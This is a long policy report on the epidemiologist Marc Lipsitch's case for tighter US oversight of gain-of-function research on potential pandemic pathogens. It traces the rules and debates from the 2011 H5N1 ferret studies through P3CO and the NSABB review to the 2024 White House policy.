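# Marc Lipsitch on US oversight of dangerous pathogen research since COVID-19

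## What is dangerous pathogen research, and why does Lipsitch want it restricted?

Marc Lipsitch is an American epidemiologist who studies how infectious diseases spread and evolve. For more than a decade he has pressed governments to restrict experiments that could create a pandemic pathogen. He moved from Harvard to Stanford in January 2026. In Stanford Medicine's *Q&A with Dr. Marc Lipsitch* (2026), he described this part of his work as finding ways to regulate dangerous experiments "without stifling important discoveries".

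The experiments in question are a type of gain-of-function research, which covers any experiment that gives an organism a new ability, usually through a genetic change. Most of this research is uncontroversial. *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues, 2023) lists examples that include bacteria that make human insulin and viruses that attack tumors. The dispute is about the small part that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause more harm.

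### Bird flu and the first rules

The argument began with H5N1 bird flu, which by 2011 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from birds, but did not pass from person to person. Two laboratories wanted to know which genetic changes would let it spread among mammals, so that health agencies could watch for those changes in nature. Each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, first asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the laboratories' papers without the details most open to misuse. In March 2012 it changed its mind, unanimously about one paper and by 12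 votes to 6 about the other.

The government had no general policy for work of this kind until soon after the March meeting, when it issued one for a wider category, dual-use research of concern (DURC). This is legitimate life-science research whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. A project came under scrutiny if it used one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, and could reasonably be expected to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent more transmissible or its consequences worse. If officials then found that the project met the definition of DURC, the funding agency weighed its risks against its benefits, reviewed a plan for reducing the risks, and could refuse funding. A companion policy in 2014 gave universities and other institutions their own duties. Epstein judges the 2012 policy both broader and shallower than the H5N1 problem called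 for, because it covered much research that could never start a pandemic and held research that could start one to no higher standard than the rest.

Stricter oversight followed in October 2014, when the White House responded to a run of safety lapses at federal laboratories by pausing new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight", known as P3CO. The framework applied to enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, or ePPPs. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reproduces its definition, which covered pathogens that were likely to spread uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious illness or death because their transmissibility or virulence had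 been enhanced. The definition excluded pathogens as they occur in nature, however dangerous.

Under P3CO, a funding agency that expected a project to create, transfer or use an ePPP had to refer it to the department above it for review. The DURC rules started from a list, whereas P3CO relied on someone predicting, before the work began, that it would produce such a pathogen. The first person to make that prediction usually worked for the funder.

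### Risks to outsiders, benefits at the margin

In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Lipsitch named three dangers: an enhanced virus could infect a laboratory worker and spread, someone could steal it, or the findings could show others how to make it. Accidents worry him because they seldom come from broken equipment. Instead, a worker thinks a live sample is dead or picks up the wrong vial, and good engineering does little to prevent such mistakes. Most known leaks infected only a few people, and he regards the H1N1 flu of 1977 as the clearest exception. He also says that laboratories have weak incentives to report their accidents.

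Mounk contrasted laboratory workers, who have at least accepted some danger, with the thousands or millions who might die from a decision they had no say in. Lipsitch makes a similar argument from research ethics. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) applied the Nuremberg Code, the postwar statement of principles for experiments on people. They read it as requiring that an experiment that endangers human life have humanitarian benefits large enough to offset the risk, and that those benefits be unattainable by safer means.

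Lipsitch doubts that the benefits are that large, because the effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus's genes. A change that makes one strain spread better may do nothing in another, or the reverse. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, gave two examples. Key mutations from the two H5N1 experiments did not reliably have the same effect even in other H5N1 viruses. Another mutation, which flu researchers had long treated as a warning sign, appeared in some samples of the 2009 pandemic strain without making them more virulent or transmissible. A list of dangerous mutations drawn from one strain could therefore lead health agencies to focus on the wrong virus.

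The most important step in Lipsitch's argument is about opportunity cost. The money and time spent on a risky experiment would otherwise go to another project, so he counts as benefit only what the experiment would add beyond the next most useful safer one. For flu, the safer alternative might be to study individual viral proteins and then look for worrying variants in wild viruses. He concedes that this "is not the same experiment" and will not give exactly the same result. But if it gives a large share of the information with none of the pandemic risk, he thinks the remaining information can hardly justify the danger.

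This way of counting also weakens a common defense of basic research, that nobody can foresee where it will lead. Lipsitch and Inglesby accept the point but observe that it applies equally to whatever experiment would replace the risky one. In *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, Evans (2018) made the related argument that the P3CO framework's principle on alternatives overlooked how quite different experiments can serve the same values.

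### The 2014 estimate and Fouchier's reply

Lipsitch and Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist now at Johns Hopkins, also estimated the risk. They began with US reports of 4 infections over 2,044 laboratory-years in biosafety level 3 laboratories, the second-highest of four containment grades, or about 0.2% a year. In models, one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of setting off uncontrolled spread. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does such work. They then supposed that the pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected, which gave an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (They print the toll of the pandemic itself as 2 million to 1.4 billion, but their inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion, and the expected 2,000 deaths fits the 17 million.)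 They called the calculation illustrative and said it might be too high, for instance because most of this work takes place in better-protected laboratories, or too low, because other countries may have laxer standards.

Ron Fouchier, who headed one of the two H5N1 projects, gave the main reply in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* in January 2015. He objected that an average over all laboratories did not account for the precautions in his own, at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. None of the infections in the US reports involved a virus, so he started from a rate of fewer than 1 infection per 70,000 person-years. He divided this by ten for sealed cabinets, training and protective equipment, then reduced it further for vaccination and prompt antiviral treatment. He cut the chance of onward spread by a factor of 100 because treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100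 for quarantine, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets and not to people. He concluded that, with ten people at work, an infection would spread beyond the laboratory less than once in 33 billion years.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*", called the factor of ten "arbitrary" and found no better support for the quarantine factor. They said the absence of viral infections proved little, since seeing none is compatible with any rate up to three divided by the years observed. For 2,044 laboratory-years that ceiling is about 0.15%, not far below their original figure. They also pointed to three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In each, staff had moved dangerous material out of high containment believing it was harmless, so the original laboratory's precautions no longer mattered.

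They argued that if viruses adapted to ferrets are mostly harmless to people, the work is somewhat less risky but also less useful, because its purpose was to learn which viruses threaten people. If only one such virus in four is dangerous to humans, the risk is a quarter of the estimate, but health agencies that rely on the findings would focus on the wrong virus three times out of four.

Fouchier was right that a national average is a poor guide to the risk at an unusually careful laboratory. But his own estimate multiplies the effects of several safeguards as if all of them would work in the same accident, and human error can defeat several at once. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a later assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this type of research at 0.002% to 0.1% for the whole United States.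 That is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's range after allowing for several laboratories, but far higher than Fouchier's estimate.

### From discovery to vaccine

One claimed benefit of knowing about dangerous viruses early is a head start on vaccines. Lipsitch and Aishani Aatresh, then a Harvard undergraduate, tested a version of that claim for the search for unknown viruses in wild animals, which they call viral prospecting. They did not study the enhancement of viruses in a laboratory. *What is the relationship between viral prospecting in animals and medical countermeasure development?* (Aatresh and Lipsitch, 2025) combined virus databases, records of international outbreaks, four official lists of priority pathogens and a survey of approved vaccines, along with a detailed history of the Ebola and Marburg viruses.

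They found that scientists had isolated 11 of the roughly 250 viruses known to infect people in animals or insects before the first recorded human outbreak. Three of those, Zika, Rift Valley fever and mpox, later caused notable outbreaks. Zika and Rift Valley fever still had no licensed human vaccine, and the vaccines used against mpox were repurposed smallpox vaccines. Systematic prospecting in this century had added no new animal virus to any of the four priority lists. There were already plenty of known targets for vaccines, since regulators had approved none against any member of 10 of the 26 virus families that infect people. Serious vaccine work on Ebola and Marburg followed large human outbreaks rather than discoveries in bats.

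Lowen, Runstadler and Lakdawala (2026), in *The value of virological research in wildlife*, argued that judging virus discovery by licensed vaccines is unfair, like judging a training regimen by the Olympic medals it produces. Early knowledge of a virus can improve diagnostic tests, warn communities near infected bat colonies, or help farms protect their animals. Lipsitch and Aatresh (2026), in *Reply to Lowen et al., "The value of virological research in wildlife"*, answered that their original article had never equated a lack of vaccines with a lack of value, and that leading advocates of virus prospecting had themselves promised vaccines.

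Lipsitch told Mounk that the study is indirect evidence in the gain-of-function dispute. It casts some doubt on one part of the usual justification, that the research leads to vaccines. If a virus found in animals rarely prompts anyone to fund a vaccine, a virus that exists only in a laboratory seems unlikely to do better. The study is less relevant to surveillance or basic understanding, and it did not compare costs and benefits. Lipsitch has since turned to the general problem of how to evaluate the benefits of risky research. In October 2025 he advertised for a postdoctoral researcher to work on it, jointly with Tony Mills of Notre Dame, a critic of how virologists have conducted this debate (Lipsitch 2025).

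### The virologists' case

Virologists who defend the research argue that viruses constantly undergo the same kinds of changes in nature, without containment. Fouchier noted that flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years over the last century, so the next one is far more likely to come from animals than from a laboratory. On this view, refusing to study how viruses become dangerous is also risky, and the people it would harm have not consented to that risk either. In a second letter (2015), Fouchier also argued that many of the safety objections apply equally to natural pathogens, which laboratories must study anyway.

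Supporters of the research also point to its results. Before the H5N1 studies, some influenza experts doubted that the virus posed a major pandemic threat, and only an experiment could prove that it was able to spread through the air between mammals. Goodrum and colleagues credit similar work with showing, years before COVID-19, that bat coronaviruses endangered people. CDC scientists used mutations identified in the ferret studies to decide where to send investigators in Cambodia and to judge the threat from another bird flu, H7N9. *Reply to Lipsitch* (2016) rejected his claim that other, safer methods had already delivered the surveillance benefits, and called for experts to assess each pathogen separately.

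Goodrum and colleagues accept that the risks of some experiments outweigh the benefits and that oversight should stop them. But they also warn that hasty or loosely drawn restrictions could delay the vaccines and antivirals needed in the next outbreak. They argue that the great majority of virology could not enhance pandemic potential and that several layers of review already existed.

On surveillance, Lipsitch and Inglesby answer that nobody knows whether the CDC chose better by using those mutations, since no one has ever identified a pandemic flu strain in advance. That is a fair reply to the claim of proven benefit, but it does not show that the information is worthless. It also doesn't answer the defenders' point about direct proof, because a safer experiment can suggest that a virus might gain an ability without settling the matter. The remaining question is how much that certainty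 is worth. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023) reported on a workshop that brought both camps together. One participant estimated that everyone agreed on more than 90% of the issues, and the organizers attributed the remaining disagreement to how individuals weigh estimated risks against benefits that nobody can anticipate.

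COVID-19 made the dispute angrier. Goodrum and colleagues argued that the evidence best supported an animal origin, and they accused a small, vocal group of confusing that question with the safety of virology in general. Lipsitch told Mounk that there is "no definitive evidence either way". He is happy to talk with people who are 99% sure of either a laboratory leak or an animal source, and objects only to those who claim certainty. His case for restriction does not depend on COVID's origin, because proof that it came from an animal would not change the record of other laboratory accidents. He had made his main arguments by 2014, and in January 2015 the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dangerous pathogen research should be stopped for good* reported his view that work on potential pandemic pathogens should end altogether.

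### Where the old rules fell short

Lipsitch complained that so few projects were ever reviewed under the P3CO framework. By the time the government reopened the rules, only three had gone to department-level review. Those three did not include two disputed projects, an mpox project meant to explain why one form of the virus is deadlier than another and a study of a recombinant SARS-CoV-2 meant to explain why the Omicron variant caused milder disease. Neither virus was among the 15 agents on the DURC list, so the projects were not flagged that way. Review under P3CO depended on whether someone expected the work to produce an ePPP, and scientists disagreed about whether it would.

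The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) describes an earlier case that raised the same difficulty, a US-funded study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in which modified bat coronaviruses could infect human cells. Critics said the study belonged under federal review. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, and the National Institutes of Health reportedly concluded that the project did not meet the criteria. Few experiments belong in the category, so a low number of referrals does not by itself prove that the rules failed, but outsiders could not check the judgments behind that number. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that HHS had approved new ePPP experiments without telling the public or describing how it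 decided.

The framework also had a narrow reach. The Congressional Research Service found that HHS was the only department that ever set up a P3CO review process. Privately funded laboratories, which by one estimate do a quarter of US research on human pathogens, could fall outside the federal rules. Lipsitch was among the lead signatories of *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO* (Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues, 2023), which answered a White House request for advice on changing both sets of rules.

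## What did Lipsitch ask for when the government reviewed its rules in 2022 and 2023?

The White House request was part of a review that began in February 2022, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked the NSABB to examine the P3CO framework and the DURC policies. That spring, Lipsitch told *Nature* that it was "no longer abstract" to think about the destruction a new virus could cause, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Clearer guidance needed for risky pathogen experiments* (2022).

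In early July he and 33 other scientists and policy specialists sent the government nine pages of recommendations, which NIH (2022) published with other public comments. Their first concern was which pathogens the framework covered. The 2017 definition required a pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and before COVID-19 a reader could take that to mean about as deadly as H5N1 or the first SARS virus. COVID-19 then showed that a virus that kills well under 1% of the people it infects can still overwhelm health systems. The signatories therefore wanted the framework to cover any work that would give efficient human-to-human spread to a pathogen of even modest virulence. They wanted this to apply even if the original pathogen had no pandemic potential, for example if someone proposed to make a relative of Ebola or rabies spread easily among people.

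The 2017 framework exempted surveillance and vaccine development. The signatories saw little danger in sequencing viruses collected in the field. But surveillance increasingly included building hybrid viruses to judge how dangerous a new virus might be, and a hybrid could itself be an ePPP. They thought vaccine work was generally safer because most of it aims at a weakened product, but they made an exception for vaccines designed to spread on their own.

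They turned Lipsitch's older arguments about benefits into questions for reviewers. For an experiment meant to improve surveillance, reviewers would ask whether any health agency had a system that could use the results. For one meant to help develop a vaccine, they would ask whether manufacturers thought the work was relevant. They also asked for reviewers from outside government, and for officials to step aside from decisions about work their own agency was funding. State and local authorities would be able to stop a project if they doubted that a laboratory met safety standards. They proposed making the reasoning public through Registered Reports, a model already used for clinical trials. A journal publishes the methods before the work starts and usually agrees to publish the results even if they are inconclusive. In this case, it would also publish the assessment of risks and benefits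 before the work starts.

In December 2022, Lipsitch and five co-authors made the argument in a *Science* article, *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, 2022). They explained why even a small gain in transmissibility should count. The last four flu pandemics all had estimated reproduction numbers below 2, meaning that each infected person infected fewer than two others on average, and nobody can predict precisely how much an experiment will raise that number. Lipsitch and his co-authors also pointed out that HHS reviewed experiments only when deciding whether to fund them, although scientists often change their plans afterwards, usually for good reasons.

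They stressed that wider review need not mean prohibition, and they admitted that no ready-made method existed for weighing the risks against the benefits. They suggested that published decisions could build up into something like case law. They also raised, but did not recommend, a much more radical idea, that perhaps no country should do work expected to increase the risk of a pandemic without the approval of other countries, especially those least able to cope with one.

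### The advisory board's report and the January letter

The NSABB released a preliminary draft in September 2022. Five of the July signatories (Tom Inglesby, Anita Cicero, Jaspreet Pannu, David Relman and Lipsitch) replied in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to the NSABB Document "Preliminary Draft Findings & Recommendations"* (2022) that the draft left out four of their most important demands. The January 2023 draft met one of these by covering the enhancement of any pathogen. The other three concerned computational design tools, evidence for claimed benefits, and publication of assessments before work began.

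The NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023) list the draft's 13 recommendations. A project would need department-level review if it was reasonably expected to enhance a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence and the result was likely to be one or both of the following:

- moderately or highly transmissible, and capable of wide and uncontrollable spread among people;
- moderately or highly virulent, and likely to cause significant illness or death.

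In every case, the result also had to be likely to pose a severe threat to public health, the capacity of health systems or national security. The board proposed ending the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work, with a procedure for urgent reviews. It also wanted the DURC policy to cover work with any human, animal or plant pathogen, instead of a list of 15 agents, if the work could reasonably be expected to have one of the seven listed effects.

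The same five authors wrote again on January 26, the day before the board voted, in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to the NSABB Document "Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science"* (2023). They praised the wider definition, the focus on the expected result, and the end of the exclusions. They also welcomed a role for research institutions throughout a project, a federal office to run the system, and a plan to share summaries of decisions.

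Their most basic objection was that the draft did not specify who decides, and at what stage, which proposals go to department-level review. Three proposals had been referred since 2017, and the mpox and SARS-CoV-2 studies were not among them, which they thought showed what happens when this is unclear. They also objected to the new "severe threat" condition, which a project had to meet to come under the policy at all. In practice, a program manager at the funding agency would have to judge the severity of the threat at the start. They thought the department should make that judgment at the end of the process.

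They repeated three of their earlier complaints: researchers could still claim benefits without supporting those claims, the public could not see assessments or dissenting views before work began, and privately funded work remained outside the framework. The last complaint was a little unfair to the board, whose draft already called for equivalent oversight regardless of funding source.

The board approved the draft unanimously, and NIH posted the final report on March 6. Before the vote, the chair, Gerald Parker, named two major changes. The report would emphasize that scientists and their institutions take the first step in identifying risky work, and it would combine the recommendations on privately funded and foreign research. An NIH official assured members that the edits would not alter the spirit of the draft. The board had already accepted the principle of covering private work. The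 first change partly answered the question of who decides, but it dealt with who flags risky work, not who in government must act on it. The other three of the five objections remained largely unaddressed. The final recommendations kept the "severe threat" condition, and neither change required better evidence of benefits or opened assessments to the public in advance.

By October 2023, when Lipsitch and 26 others responded to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), they had come to accept the "severe threat" condition. In that response, Inglesby and colleagues wrote that the condition ensured that covered work would involve significant risk. But they interpreted a severe threat as creating a new organism that can spread widely, or making one that already spreads widely more harmful. Under that interpretation, the condition hardly narrows the rule for anything contagious.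 It would mainly exclude pathogens that are dangerous to the person infected but cannot spread far.

They also suggested that the scientists who score grant applications flag possible ePPP work, as they already flag concerns about human subjects or animal welfare. The funding agency would then have to explain in writing why it was or was not referring the project for department-level review. The agency would still make the decision, but there would be a record that someone else could check.

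### Lists or outcomes

OSTP asked whether limiting the board's DURC proposal to certain pathogens would make it more manageable. The options were agents already under federal security rules, pathogens in the two highest risk groups, and work that needs one of the two highest levels of containment. Inglesby and colleagues opposed all three because each focused on the organism a scientist starts with, while the danger to the public comes from the organism that might result. The limits would also depend on agreement on what to call an organism, and names become less reliable as engineering becomes more powerful. They accepted the government publishing lists as illustrations, as long as a pathogen's absence from a list did not exempt it.

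Many virologists thought an outcome standard required predictions that nobody could make. "Who decides what's reasonable, and who decides what's anticipated?" the virologist Angela Rasmussen asked in an interview with *The New York Times* (Zimmer and Mueller 2023). Lipsitch and his co-authors had asked nearly the same question the day before, but they wanted a clearer procedure rather than the narrower rule Rasmussen wanted.

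Rasmussen, Gronvall and colleagues (2024), in *Virology—the path forward*, gave two examples of how poorly experts predict results. One was an altered mousepox virus that overcame vaccination in 2001, which surprised the researchers, though others argued afterwards that it was foreseeable. The other was H5N1, which some researchers had believed could never spread between mammals. Rasmussen and colleagues proposed instead to judge a project by the pathogen it starts with, to reassess the risk as results come in, and to have scientists report worrying findings without fear of blame.

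The H5N1 example is a problem for Lipsitch's side, because a scientist who was sure the virus could not adapt would have seen nothing to report. Inglesby and colleagues relied on a low threshold to deal with this. They accepted OSTP's suggested definition of "reasonably anticipated", which requires only that a relevant expert expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". A project would probably meet that test when experts disagree as openly as they did over H5N1. Reporting results afterwards has a more serious weakness, because the dangerous pathogen already exists by then. It would still catch surprises that no forecast could, so a policy could use both forecasts and later reporting. The July 2022 recommendations had already called for guidelines on when scientists should test what they have made.

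Inglesby and colleagues proposed rules of thumb to make prediction easier. Reviewers would presume that a study needed closer review if it made an already dangerous pathogen more transmissible or virulent in an animal that resembles humans in the relevant respects, as the H5N1 projects did with ferrets. The same presumption would apply to work that combined genetic material from two pathogens when either was already at least moderately virulent or transmissible. Reviewers would presume that adapting a virus to mice to test drugs or vaccines did not need closer review, unless researchers were selecting for airborne spread.

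Both camps opposed limiting the ePPP definition to pathogens that spread through the respiratory route, an option OSTP had asked about. Inglesby and colleagues objected that more transmissible cholera could cause terrible epidemics in poorer countries. Rasmussen and colleagues made a similar point about polio.

### Would wider review chill research?

Gigi Gronvall, who works at the Johns Hopkins center that Inglesby directs, told the board that its scope was too broad and would slow or stop necessary work. Rasmussen, Gronvall and colleagues argued that the extra burden would fall mainly on everyday viruses such as seasonal flu and herpes, because work on more dangerous ones already receives close review. Most of these projects would prove low-risk, they said, but scientists would have to wait for an overloaded system to confirm it. They doubted that a COVID-19 vaccine could have arrived within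 a year without the exemption for vaccine development, since researchers first had to adapt the virus for tests in small animals.

They also said that oversight was already discouraging research. NIH had turned down projects even after they passed P3CO review, often after months or years of delay, and many scientists had stopped proposing work that would need the review. They cited the first SARS virus as a precedent. Many institutions stopped studying it when the government put it under special security rules. They argued that this left the country less prepared for COVID-19.

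Inglesby and colleagues conceded that more projects would need oversight and that this would cost more. They gave three answers to the claim that this would chill science:

1. The experiments covered would still be a tiny share of science, and a small share even of virology and microbiology.
2. Society already restricts research for much less serious reasons, such as sparing participants in a small study from social stigma or reducing the suffering of laboratory animals.
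3. Weak oversight could allow an accident or attack that provokes hasty and unreasonable restrictions.

They predicted that the vast majority of experiments, including those on influenza, coronaviruses, HIV and tuberculosis, would "clearly fall outside" the requirements for enhanced review.

The first answer matters most because it is the only one that disputes how much research the rules would affect. The second justifies a burden without showing that it is small, and the third is a guess about politics. But the prediction behind the first answer is less certain than it sounds. Inglesby and colleagues defined "moderately transmissible" as able to sustain spread in a community, and "moderately virulent" as causing illness that impairs at least some core function. Seasonal flu appears to meet both definitions. The rules' effect on research therefore depends almost entirely on whether someone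 can reasonably expect an experiment to make the virus worse, and on how quickly an official will confirm that it won't. Mark Denison, a virologist on the NSABB, voted for the report but complained that the draft had no way to exclude research quickly.

Inglesby and colleagues acknowledged reports that recent ePPP reviews had been slow, and said it was "crucial" to have enough resources to clear ordinary experiments rapidly. Their rule of thumb about mice would also have spared much of the animal testing that worried Rasmussen and colleagues from enhanced review. But the rule was only a suggestion, and the version of the board's recommendations that Rasmussen and colleagues criticized contained no such exception.

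The SARS example shows that a heavy burden can drive scientists out of a field. It is weaker evidence about the board's plan, because the special security rules covered research with the virus in general, while department-level review would apply to a few kinds of experiment. Not all microbiologists shared the alarm, either. A week before the vote, the American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Commends NSABB's Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework* (2023) supported the board's work.

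Inglesby and colleagues firmly opposed a broad exemption for vaccine and surveillance work because they thought it would tempt scientists to exaggerate what their research could do in those areas. They cited the 1918 flu virus. The scientists who reconstructed it had called the benefits "obvious and manifold", but Inglesby and colleagues argued that every public health benefit claimed for the work came either from the virus's genetic sequence or from existing biological knowledge, so nobody had needed the live virus. They wanted reviewers to count a link to vaccines or surveillance as a benefit instead of grounds for exemption. Reviewers could quickly approve routine steps, such as producing fast-growing strains for vaccine manufacture, and then use those decisions as precedents.

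### How to reach privately funded laboratories

P3CO did not apply to research without federal funding. The institutional DURC policy did cover privately funded projects at any institution that received federal money for life sciences research, although Pannu and colleagues had written that neither set of rules applied to such projects. OSTP was considering a merged policy with the same coverage, which would leave out only institutions that took no such money. Boston University cited the lack of federal funding as one reason a government committee had not vetted the disputed SARS-CoV-2 study, although federal money had paid for some of the tools.

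Inglesby and colleagues wanted binding regulation of every institution and cited the federal rules on human subjects research as a precedent. Those rules apply to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and the signatories said the rules "clearly" cover private institutions as well as public ones.

Nir Eyal and other bioethicists had told the board the opposite in December 2022, saying that the human-subjects rules do not cover privately funded studies (comment in NIH's *Compiled Written Public Comments to the National Science Advisory Board on Biosecurity*, 2023). That is too sweeping, because the rules can apply where an agency regulates the research. But it points to a weakness in the precedent, because a private study comes under the rules only if an agency already has some power over it, and the signatories did not name an agency with that power over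 privately funded pathogen research. They acknowledged that the government would have to work out the best legal approach and then write new regulations. NSABB members thought it would most likely take an act of Congress, and Parker called the problem "a hard one to solve". In August 2024, Kuiken's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* still listed oversight of privately funded work among the options for Congress.

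As a second choice, the signatories suggested following the model of NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different sources. An institution that receives any NIH support for such research must follow the guidelines in all its recombinant DNA projects, including privately funded ones, and NIH encourages everyone else to comply voluntarily. The government could copy this approach without new regulations. The signatories preferred binding rules because ePPP research could do much more harm than recombinant DNA research. Pannu and colleagues had suggested that journals also apply pressure by refusing to publish ePPP or DURC studies unless the government had reviewed them or confirmed that they did not need review.

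### The *Bulletin* task force

Lipsitch also served on an international task force on research with pandemic risks, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* convened in 2022. Its members included virologists, biosafety experts, social scientists and a philosopher. Their report, *A Framework for Tomorrow's Pathogen Research*, appeared in February 2024. It covered research that enhances pathogens, research on known pandemic pathogens that could still spread widely, and research on pathogens whose characteristics are not yet known.

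The task force recommended that research with pandemic risks should have "high-probability benefits for public health". It said that scientists should, where feasible, use safer stand-ins for dangerous pathogens, or study human viruses by removing abilities instead of adding them. It also called for international protocols and for monitoring at local, national and international levels.

In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Report calls for regulations around dangerous pathogen research* (2024), Lipsitch described a debate polarized between people who thought scientists could regulate themselves and people who wanted to ban whole categories of research, as Florida had done. He found it "amazing" that task force members with such different backgrounds had agreed on principles with "some teeth". He thought the most important principle was that research that risks a pandemic needs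 special regulation, and that this is a matter for the public, not just for scientists. The agreement is not entirely independent support for his earlier proposals, since Relman was one of the task force's four chairs and Jesse Bloom, another July 2022 signatory, was one of its two directors.

He also raised the issue of fairness. Wealthy countries usually get the benefits of research first, while poorer ones may get them late or never and are likely to face more than their share of the risk.

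The group argued at length about how strongly to insist on a public health benefit. Lipsitch himself said that scientific benefit alone "is not good enough" and that there must be "a clear path to a public health benefit" before society accepts any risk to public health. That goes further than the NSABB, which asked only that the potential benefits justify the remaining risk. Applied literally, his standard would rule out basic experiments that carry even a slight risk to the public and have no known practical use yet, which is the kind of work many virologists most want to protect. When he was asked how likely a laboratory leak was to start another pandemic, he said, "I don't know the magnitude of the risk", and added that there was a responsibility to minimize it. He hoped the government's new policy would come soon and follow the task force's recommendations.

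## Why did Lipsitch give the 2024 White House policy an A minus?

On May 6, 2024, the White House replaced both DURC policies and the P3CO framework with a single set of rules. OSTP's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) applied to every federal agency that funds such work, and was to take effect a year later to give agencies time to rewrite their procedures. The next day, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. He called it "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways than the old guidance". But he said "the transparency is far from transparent", and was disappointed by how little the government would tell the public about the risky research it reviewed.

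### How the policy was to work

The United States Government (2024) divided the research into two categories. Category 1 is dual-use research of concern, tested for much as before but with nine listed effects instead of seven and a much longer list of pathogens and toxins. That list includes everything covered by the federal security rules for dangerous agents, as well as most pathogens in the two highest risk groups, though not HIV or tuberculosis.

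Category 2 is smaller and covers more dangerous work. It includes work expected to make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity in people, if the result would be a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP), the policy's term for much the same thing as an ePPP. A PEPP is likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause moderate to severe disease, and may pose a significant threat to public health, health systems or national security. Such work falls in Category 2 however harmless the original pathogen was. The category also covers work with extinct pandemic pathogens such as the 1918 flu virus, even if nobody enhances them.

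Guidance that the United States Government (2024) issued with the policy works through several imaginary projects. In one of them, a laboratory wants to learn what determines how well coronaviruses spread. It would start with the MERS virus, and the researchers expect some altered versions to spread more easily than the natural one. The project would go through these steps:

1. The lead scientist tells the funding agency and the university that the project may belong in Category 2.
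2. The agency judges the project's scientific merit, and goes further only if it is considering paying for the work.
3. A university committee of at least five people decides whether the project meets the definition, and the agency checks that decision.
4. The committee and the scientist weigh the risks against the benefits and draft a plan for reducing the risks.
5. The agency refers the project to the department above it, where a panel reviews the assessment and the plan. Panel members must come from offices that do not report directly to the head of the agency that may fund the work.
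6. The panel recommends funding the project, refusing it or changing it. The agency makes the final decision, and the experiments cannot start until it finds that the potential benefits justify the risks.

A Category 1 project would not need the department's review. Federal reviewers were to aim to finish within 90 days of receiving the university's plan. If any project unexpectedly became dangerous, the scientist had to stop work and report it. A university that broke the rules could lose federal money for the project and its other life sciences research. The government said it would not fund either category in China, Russia, Iran and four other countries, apart from exceptional cases.

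The panel's advice was not binding. The agency had to give the panel 72 hours' notice before starting to fund a project, and the department had to record any substantial departure from the panel's recommendations. According to Epstein, a negative department-level review under the 2017 guidance had been enough to block funding, so the new policy was weaker on this point.

The guidance suggests that the MERS researchers could consider computer models, weakened strains or isolated proteins instead. But the policy ruled out a riskier method only if a safer one would answer the same question equally well. Lipsitch would accept a somewhat less complete answer from a safer method, so the policy could allow a project that he would reject.

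### Clearer rules

Under P3CO, HHS had reviewed one more proposal, which it turned down in 2024. Epstein contrasts the total of four with a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create ePPPs. Some respondents may have worked at the same institution, but he still concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review.

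The new policy adopted the low threshold for "reasonably anticipated" that Lipsitch and his co-signatories had supported. Under the guidance, an outcome can be reasonably anticipated even if its likelihood is below 50%. The guidance gives the example of a pandemic flu experiment that experts think will probably weaken the virus but might make it more transmissible. That experiment needs Category 2 review, but one with a merely conceivable bad outcome does not.

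The guidance also covers the two viruses behind the disputed projects that P3CO had missed. It includes a hypothetical mpox project much like the real one and treats it as a candidate for Category 1. It no longer counts the Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2 as a potential pandemic pathogen, because most people now have some immunity, but an experiment expected to make Omicron more virulent might still create a PEPP. Scientists could have had the same argument about the disputed SARS-CoV-2 study under the new rules, because its category would still have depended on the results they expected.

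### What the public would have learned

Under the policy, agencies would send senior White House officials an annual summary of their decisions, including the assessments of risks and benefits. The public would get a joint annual report covering only the types of Category 2 experiments funded and their expected benefits, risks and safeguards. Agencies would also disclose the kinds of expertise on their panels. They were to do all this only "to the extent practicable". Universities had to publish their review procedures, but not the details of any case.

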